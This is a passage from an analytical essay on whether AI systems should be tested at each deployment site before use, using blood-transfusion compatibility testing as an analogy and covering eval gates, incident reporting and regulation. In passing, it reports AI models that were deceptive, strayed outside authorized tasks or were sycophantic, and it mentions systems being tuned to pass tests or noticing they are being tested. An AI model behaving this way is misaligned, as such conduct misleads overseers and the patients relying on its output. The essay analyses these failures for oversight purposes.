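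*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this problem. Spotify, where Schultzberg works, and many other software companies use A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare the outcomes. These tests are slow, so teams would like to release a change as soon as it scores well on an offline test. Schultzberg defines a gate as a rule that releases changes with high offline scores, drops those with low scores, and sends the rest to an A/B test.

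Developers usually validate an offline test by showing that its grades agree with human grades. But Schultzberg argues that a test can serve as a gate only if changes that raise its score also tend to improve the outcome for users. He borrows this distinction from drug trials, where a drug may improve a blood marker without lengthening anyone's life, even if patients with a better marker live longer.

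If x is the change in the test score, a team that accepts a risk of α should release only when

P(the change does not improve the outcome | x) ≤ α

The team has to estimate this probability from past changes that have both a test result and an A/B result. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support assistant, the effects on test scores explain 60% of the variation in the effects on outcomes. A rise of 2.94 points in the test score then predicts a rise of about 0.28 points in the share of problems solved, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That leaves a 10% chance of no improvement. With α at 10%, the gate would release 14% of changes and drop 6%. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though the relationship is fairly strong.

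Noise in both measurements can lower the estimate. In this example, the raw data would suggest that test scores explain only 24% of the variation. Mixing different kinds of change can raise it. Schultzberg constructs two kinds for which the test predicts nothing, but when he combines them, it appears to explain 81%. An AI grader can also favor one version, and adding test cases makes the result more precise without removing that bias. If the grader recognizes good answers from the new version three percentage points less often than good answers from the old one, a true gain of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25.

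Once the gate is running, the team measures outcomes only for changes with middling test scores. If high scores gradually stop leading to solved problems, the A/B tests on middling changes may look the same as before, while the team keeps releasing high-scoring changes that do nothing or do harm. Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random fraction of the changes that would have passed the gate and, if necessary, some of those that would have failed. The choice has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to pick changes they already doubted, which may not be typical.

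He tried his method on an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy, which had shown different readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, differences in clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. To keep the risk at 10%, the gate would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it released nothing and sent all 183 pairs to an A/B test.

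The Upworthy result shows that the gate correctly blocks every release when the test is irrelevant. It doesn't show that offline tests are generally useless, because Schultzberg deliberately chose clarity as an unlikely predictor of clicks, which a headline can attract by withholding information. OpenAI's forecasts did much better, but they used the same grader on the same kinds of misbehavior before and after release.

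Few sites could build such a gate. In Schultzberg's simulations with 100 past changes, the share of bad releases exceeded its 5% target about a fifth of the time, and most hospitals will never make 100 comparable changes to one system. Hospitals can still use random audits. The invented hospital could pick 20 of its 1,000 letters at random each week and have a reviewer compare the signed letter and the original draft with the record. After three months it would have reviewed 260 letters, enough to notice if the drafts had become much worse than the test predicted. The signed letters would also show how many dangerous drafts the doctors miss, which the replay couldn't measure.

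### Reporting failures and near misses

Random audits find common problems, but rare ones may surface only when many sites report what they see. British hospitals have done this through SHOT since November 1996. Its first report covered 141 questionnaires from 12 months, in seven categories of event. In 2025 it received 4,046 reports. Much of that growth comes from collecting more kinds of event. Near misses, which are errors caught before the blood reached the patient, made up 33.9% of the 2025 total.

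Near misses are useful because they far outnumber the accidents they could have led to. Rosa and Narayan's *Moments that matter* describes a porter who collected a unit for the wrong patient because two patients had the same surname. Ward staff noticed, and nobody was harmed. The investigation found that the porters' electronic system was unfit for purpose, so the hospital told porters not to collect blood without the patient's full details. If the hospital had counted only injuries, it would have had no reason to investigate.

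It is harder to show that reporting reduces harm. In *Key Messages and Progress Update*, Narayan writes that several once-devastating reactions have become much less common over SHOT's 30 years, and that ABO-incompatible transfusions continue to decline. She credits staff who reported incidents and changed their practice. That is plausible, but blood services also changed in other ways over that time, and there was no comparable country without a scheme to compare with the United Kingdom. Errors still account for 83% of reports. Rosa and Narayan say that studies consistently show a benefit from reporting near misses, but their main example is a system that logged 819 events in 19 months, 68% of which staff had intercepted before the blood was issued. These figures show where the checks work, but they don't show that errors became rarer afterwards.

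Reporting also depends on staff feeling safe. In a 2023 survey, some British laboratory staff said they had faced rudeness or disciplinary action after raising safety concerns. A rise in reports can therefore mean that care is getting worse or that people are more willing to speak up.

SHOT has no regulatory authority. In July 2025 it published safety standards that turn its findings into requirements, so that hospitals can check their own compliance. The standards were partly a response to the public inquiry into how thousands of British patients got HIV or hepatitis C from infected blood. The inquiry recommended that every National Health Service organization have a way to implement SHOT's recommendations and monitor the results. Scotland told its health boards to submit an assessment by February 2026, but Narayan reports that progress varies and that nobody has provided dedicated funding.

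Automated driving shows what AI incident reporting can look like and where it falls short. The US road safety agency requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California has also collected reports of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving during a test, often because a human takes over. These are the closest thing to a near miss. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, list the gaps:

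- The crash reports don't include the distance driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.
- Several reports may describe one crash, and early reports may be incomplete or unverified.
- Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash.
- Disengagement counts depend on the roads and conditions that each company chooses, and California's historical reports left out simulations, private roads and driving in other states.

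Lin and colleagues still see a use for the reports, which can reveal a dangerous fault but can't show which company's cars are safer. For that, researchers need the distance driven and a fair comparison, as in a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. That study was possible only because Waymo supplied the mileage, which gave an interested party control of the evidence.

An AI version of SHOT would need information from both the hospital and the vendor, because the hospital knows that a letter omitted a blood thinner, but perhaps only the vendor knows exactly which version of the assistant wrote it. Each report should identify the version, the instructions, the task and the number of similar tasks the system had handled. The scheme should also record near misses. If a doctor restores the missing medicine before signing the letter, the patient is safe, but the assistant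 has still failed, and the same omission could reach a patient at another hospital. Using the reports to rank hospitals or vendors would be a mistake, because it would reward those that report least.

### Keeping a shared history

A record of past failures helps only if someone reads it in time. Tomlinson and colleagues explain how staff overlooked a recorded antibody in the six British cases from 2025. One patient with a known anti-Jka moved to another hospital in a planned transfer, but the handover left out the antibody. In the other five cases, the information was available on Sp-ICE, a shared system for looking up results, but staff opened it only after the transfusion. The technology had worked in those cases, but staff had no reason to look before giving the blood.

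Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows the information to doctors instead. *Just‐in‐time display of minor red blood cell antibodies* (Pettit, Winstead and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert in the patient's electronic record that lists current and past antibodies and sorts patients into three levels of difficulty. A pregnant woman with only anti-E is "easy", while a patient with sickle cell disease and about eight antibodies is "difficult". The alert recommends that doctors reserve red cells in advance, and they did so 850 times in a year. This shows that doctors acted on the alerts, but not that fewer patients had reactions. The alert uses only Vanderbilt's own laboratory records, so it could not have helped a patient whose antibody was on file elsewhere. Preventing all six British cases would have required both a shared record and an automatic alert.

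A similar record for AI pairings could hold:

- the exact version, instructions, tools and permissions;
- the kind of site, its users and its tasks;
- each test, with its date, definition of failure, number of cases and number of failures;
- every known failure and near miss, with the conditions that produced it;
- any withdrawal or repair, and whether a later test confirmed that the repair worked.

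An AI system, like a patient, may have a clean record only because nobody tested it at the right time, so the number of tests matters as much as the number of failures.

Blood banks treat an old antibody as permanent, but AI sites shouldn't treat every old fault that way, since a new version may no longer have it. A known fault can also get worse, as calculator hacking did in GPT-5.4. A site should therefore keep testing new versions for old faults, even after several clean results.

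The record should also appear automatically. When a hospital installs a new version or grants a new permission, the software could look up similar pairings and hold the change until a named person has read about any serious failures. Hospitals would have to remove patients' details before sharing cases, and vendors might resist publishing faults in their products. A shared record could start with the version, the type of failure and the conditions, which would often be enough for another hospital to build its own test case.

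## Should the test be compulsory, who should run it, and when may it be skipped?

American law requires hospitals to have procedures that would reveal incompatible blood, but it also lets them transfuse before testing is complete if the patient might otherwise die. A law that made compatibility tests compulsory for AI systems would need an exception too, because a test can do harm by keeping people from using a helpful system.

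### Blood in an emergency

Paragraph (e) of 21 CFR 606.151, as FindLaw prints it, makes an exception for life-threatening emergencies. A laboratory must have procedures to speed up transfusion in these cases and must keep a record of each one, with a full justification signed by a physician. Nobody has to grant permission beforehand, which would take time the patient doesn't have, but the physician who signs is accountable for the decision.

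Doctors who skip the crossmatch still choose the blood carefully. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the blood bank keeps units of packed group O red cells ready, because patients of any ABO group can receive them, and sends at least four at once. Women, and young men if possible, start with D-negative units. Meanwhile the laboratory runs the usual tests, which can take more than 50 minutes, and staff switch to matched units as soon as they can.

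*Safety of Uncrossmatched ABO-Compatible RBCs in Alloimmunized Patients with Bleeding* (Ringel, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,109 patients who received 63,373 units without a crossmatch between 2001 and 2015. The antibody screen was positive in 413 patients, and for 394 of them the hospital replaced the first units with ones that lacked the matching antigen. The other 19 received incompatible cells. One had signs of mild hemolysis, and none had a severe reaction.

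Radkay, Triulzi and Yazer (2012) followed 218 recipients of uncrossmatched blood in *Low risk of hemolysis after transfusion of uncrossmatched red blood cells*. Seven had a clinically significant antibody that was active on the day of transfusion. One of those seven had detectable hemolysis, which is 0.5% of all recipients but 14% of those at risk.

Uncrossmatched blood is safe for most patients because few of them have a dangerous antibody. The evidence about those who do is limited. None of 19 such patients had a severe reaction, but the true rate could still be as high as 15%. Ringel and colleagues also list 27 patients from earlier publications who received incompatible cells, six of whom had a hemolytic reaction. Four of those six come from reports on only one or two patients, which doctors probably published because of the reaction.

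The Berlin hospital may also have missed some reactions, because it ran specific tests for hemolysis only when a doctor suspected it, and heavy bleeding makes the results hard to interpret. The bleeding may also protect patients, since they lose both antibodies and incompatible cells. A stable patient would not have that protection. Ringel and colleagues want incompatible transfusion to remain an exception.

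### When waiting does more harm

Delaying a transfusion can also kill. In the United Kingdom in 2025, 15 deaths followed delayed transfusions, compared with six that followed hemolytic reactions. Narayan and colleagues report that reviewers judged that the delay probably contributed to six of the 15 deaths and possibly to the other nine. Three more patients died after delays in receiving a concentrate of clotting factors.

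These figures do not show that hospitals test too much. Compatibility testing causes only some of the delays, and others can occur because nobody ordered the blood in time. Testing also helps keep the number of hemolytic deaths low.

Delaying the use of an AI system can also do harm. In the invented hospital, 4% of the doctors' own letters contained a dangerous error, compared with 0.5% of the assistant's drafts in the test. At 1,000 discharges a week, that is 40 dangerous letters from the doctors or five from the assistant. If the test takes three weeks, the hospital sends out 105 more dangerous letters than it would have with the assistant.

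The hospital can't know this beforehand, because the assistant might instead be a bad one that makes dangerous errors in 10% of letters, 60 a week more than the doctors. Let p be the chance that the assistant is bad, and w the number of weeks that a bad one would run before somebody stopped it. Testing first prevents more dangerous letters than it causes if

p × 60 × w > (1 − p) × 35 × 3

If the hospital would stop a bad assistant after three weeks, testing first is worthwhile only if p is above 37%. If a bad assistant would run for half a year, the threshold drops to 6%. The calculation assumes that the test is always right and that doctors sign the drafts unchanged, so the exact numbers matter little. But it shows that a compulsory test is most useful where failures would stay hidden for a long time.

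### What AI rules require

AI rules mostly require tests of a model or product, which the developer runs once. They rarely require a test of a pairing.

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance for its intended purpose. The deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure that the data it supplies are relevant, and monitor the system's operation. The act does not generally require the deployer to test the system on its own cases before use, and a tool that only drafts letters may not count as high-risk.

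The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, December 2027 for systems sold on their own and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate these models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

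The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, have issued guidance that asks hospitals to assess the risks and biases of AI tools and to monitor their quality in use. This comes closer to testing the tool and the hospital together, but the guidance is voluntary.

The most recent federal step is also voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external safety auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

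Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
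| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on the pace of development |

All three proposals focus on developers of the most advanced models. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act set duties according to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. Another draft from June did not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). As far as these summaries show, a hospital could comply with all of them without testing its assistant on its own patients' notes.

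Transfusion law puts the duty to test on the laboratory that issues the blood for a particular patient. It also lets the laboratory choose the method, as long as its procedures would reveal an incompatibility. An AI law could copy both features.

### A release that a company stopped itself

Companies sometimes hold back a product even when no law requires it. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

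This shows that a voluntary test can stop a release even when the developer has a commercial reason to go ahead, but not that such tests reliably do so. In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite testers' unease. OpenAI also set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and could have changed it. Its decision to stop the release protected hospitals only from faults in the model, not from faults that appear when a sound model is used with a particular hospital's records.

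### The case for a legal requirement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

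The best argument for his plan is competition. If one company spends three months testing and its rival doesn't, the rival gets the customers, so even a company that wants to test has reason to hurry. A law that binds both removes that advantage. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly argue that companies that only claim to care about safety may win in the short term while harming society. The people harmed often had no say. A patient, for example, doesn't choose the software that writes the discharge letter, and usually can't tell whether anyone tested it.

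Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. This also matters for a compatibility test, because if passing it protected a vendor from lawsuits, the vendor would want the easiest test the law allowed.

A practical objection is that lawmaking is slow. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, during which a system updated six times a year would go through nine versions. A law that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to write the duty broadly, as the FDA did when it replaced "tests"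 with "procedures" in the transfusion rule.

### The case against it

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the leading companies want rules that would block new competitors.

The worry is reasonable because much of the cost of testing is fixed. A test like the invented hospital's needs about 400 cases whether a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a week or 20. A vendor with three customers may have to prepare the same documents as one with 3,000. If the law makes testing expensive, the companies that are already ahead can afford it most easily.

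Anthropic's draft bill gives the suspicion some support. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill requires developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it arguably makes stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now. If he is right, the company's influence would make the rule too weak, whereas Sacks's charge suggests a rule that keeps competitors out. Legislators can guard against both by writing the rules themselves and exempting small developers from the most expensive duties.

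In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also says fears about AI are turning into a panic. He argues that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports this point. But one company's decision to slow down doesn't bind its competitors, and a developer's test can't cover what happens at each deployment site.

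Distrust of the companies can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself and thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, we still wouldn't know whether a test prevents harm.

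### Spending the effort elsewhere

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have different priorities. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

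Their view is particularly strong here because a test mainly catches failures that somebody thought to look for, while a hospital that can quickly notice and correct mistakes is protected against many that nobody predicted. The transfusion evidence supports this, since a better crossmatch would not have helped the two British patients whose blood units the staff checked at the nurses' station.

Resilience helps less when the first failure is severe. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, good recovery procedures limit the damage but don't prevent it. Resilience also tends to be vague. An inspector can ask to see a test result, but would find it much harder to check whether a hospital could cope with a problem it has never had. A hospital needs some testing and some resilience, but the money spent on testing harmless systems would often do more good paying someone to review letters.

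The arguments support a narrow legal duty. A site should have to test a pairing before use if a failure could seriously harm people who didn't choose the system and would be hard to notice or impossible to undo. The duty should cover the discharge-letter assistant, which meets both conditions, but not a tool that suggests titles for a hospital's newsletter, which meets neither.

### Who should run the test

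The developer, the deployer and an outside evaluator each lack something that a good compatibility test needs.

| Tester | Access | Incentive | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's inner workings, but seldom the site's records | Wants to release and sell the system | Knows the model and its usual faults |
| Deployer | Real cases, tools and staff, but rarely the model itself | Suffers if the system fails, but may already have paid for it | Can recognize a harmful mistake, but may know little about testing |
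| Outside evaluator | Whatever the other two allow | Independent, unless it relies on one of them for fees | Knows how to test, but needs local experts to judge the results |

Developers' incentives are a serious problem even if nobody lies. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software recognized emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. An AI developer wouldn't need to cheat like this, because it could keep adjusting its system until it did well on the test cases, without making it any better at the customer's work.

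Outside evaluators have less reason to favor the product, but their independence depends on who pays them. Under the White House accord, the developer hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government staff, although a government may struggle to recruit enough people with the right skills. Limited access is another difficulty. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish white-box auditors, who can examine a model's inner workings and training, from black-box auditors, who see only its inputs and outputs. Outside researchers usually have only black-box access, which lets them count dangerous letters but not find out why the assistant wrote them or whether it had detected signs of a test.

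Blood services already divide the work sensibly. The supplier tests every donation for blood group and infection, and the hospital laboratory tests it against the patient. The same division would suit AI:

- **The developer** tests each version for general hazards, identifies it exactly, announces changes in advance, and provides a way to run the test.
- **The deployer** supplies the cases, defines failure, sets the threshold and decides whether the pairing passes.
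- **The outside evaluator** checks a random sample of both parties' tests and runs tests for sites that are too small to do it themselves.

The deployer should be ultimately responsible for the test, because it is the only one of the three that can see the AI system and its deployment environment together. The manager who bought the system shouldn't decide whether it passes, since a failure would make the purchase look like a mistake. At the invented hospital, the doctors who grade the drafts could report to the head of patient safety rather than to that manager.

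Whoever controls a change to the system should be responsible for any harm it causes. If the vendor changes the model without telling the hospital, the hospital's pass no longer covers the system, and the vendor should answer for the consequences. The hospital should answer for them if it lets the assistant send letters without a new test. The record of versions and permissions that keeps a pass valid would also help a court tell these cases apart.

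### 300,000 tests a year

A law that required a full test of every pairing would be very expensive. Suppose that 10,000 hospitals and clinics each use five AI models, and that each model is updated six times a year:

5 models × 10,000 sites × 6 updates = 300,000 pairings to test each year

If each test used 400 cases and two doctors checked every case, doctors would have to do 240 million checks in total. At five minutes per check, that is 20 million hours, or 2,000 hours per site, which is about one doctor working full-time on AI testing. A large hospital might be able to spare one, but a clinic with four doctors could not.

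Small sites would also have too few cases. A clinic that writes 20 discharge letters a week produces about 170 between updates, so it could not collect 400 fresh letters for each version. It would do better to join with similar clinics or have a doctor check every draft in full, which is feasible at 20 a week.

The burden shrinks quickly if the law concentrates on the pairings that matter. The shares in this table are assumptions.

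| Rule | Full tests a year |
|---|---|
| Test every update of five models at every site | 300,000 |
| Count only one of the five models, because the other four do low-risk work | 60,000 |
| Fully test only the two updates a year that change the model substantially | 20,000 |
| Exempt the 70% of sites where staff check every output against its source | 6,000 |

Each of the remaining 3,000 sites would run two tests a year, which would take about 133 hours of checking. That is a reasonable amount of work for a system that could harm patients. The last exemption is the weakest, because staff may stop checking carefully once they trust the system. A site should have to show through random audits that its staff still catch mistakes.

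The savings also require someone to decide which updates are substantial. The vendor knows most about the change but has an incentive to call it minor. An outside evaluator could check a few updates labeled minor each year, and a vendor that mislabeled one could lose the right to label updates minor.

### Which pairings could pass on records alone?

Blood banks avoid most physical crossmatches by checking records, and a site could do something similar for some updates. The conditions could follow those for the electronic crossmatch:

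- The site has already passed two full tests of the same task, one of them recent.
- Neither the site's own records nor a shared record shows a serious failure of this version at a similar task.
- The vendor has described the update and declared it minor.
- The instructions, tools, permissions and groups of patients are the same as before.
- Software confirms that the installed version is the one in the record, and blocks it otherwise.

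If any of these is missing, the site runs the full test, just as a patient with an old antibody needs a physical crossmatch. Records won't include a change the vendor didn't know about, so the site should keep rerunning old cases automatically.

A hospital group could also use records to extend a pass to another of its hospitals. If six hospitals share the same record system, instructions and letter template, and three of them have passed, the other three could start with a small sample. Sixty cases would be enough to detect a gross mismatch, because if none failed, the failure rate would probably be below 5%. But the Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at four health systems, so hospitals shouldn't assume they are alike just because they bought the same software.

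The electronic crossmatch works because ABO compatibility follows a known rule. Group O red cells, for example, are ABO-compatible with every patient, even those they haven't been tested against. We have no such rule for concluding that an AI system that works at one hospital will work at another. Records can therefore justify keeping an existing pass after a small change, but a dangerous system shouldn't get its first pass from records.

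### Starting without a test

Emergencies that justify skipping the test should be rarer for AI than for blood, because there is usually a safe alternative to using the AI. A patient who is bleeding to death needs red cells within minutes, but a hospital without an AI assistant can keep writing letters as it did before. A vendor's sales deadline or a promise to the board does not count as such an emergency.

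Some cases justify skipping the test. Suppose the vendor discovers that outsiders can read patients' notes through the assistant, and issues a new version that fixes the flaw. The hospital can't keep using the old version while it tests the new one. It could switch the assistant off during testing, and probably should if the assistant only drafts discharge letters. But if the flaw were in a system that warns intensive care staff when a patient's heart is failing, switching it off could cost lives, and installing the untested version might be safer.

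The rules for emergency blood suggest how to do this:

1. A named senior doctor signs a statement of the danger, the alternatives and the reasons for not waiting.
2. The hospital starts with the safest configuration, as blood banks start with group O cells. The system may show warnings, for instance, but may not change a drug dose.
3. Testing begins at once and continues while the system runs. In Berlin, this let staff switch 394 of the 413 patients with a positive antibody screen to suitable blood.
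4. The permission ends after a fixed period, such as two weeks, unless the pairing has passed by then.
5. Someone outside the department reviews the record afterwards.

The review should also count how often each site uses the exception. One declared emergency in two years is probably real. A hospital that declares one at every update has either chosen an unreliable vendor or is using the exception to get around the law.
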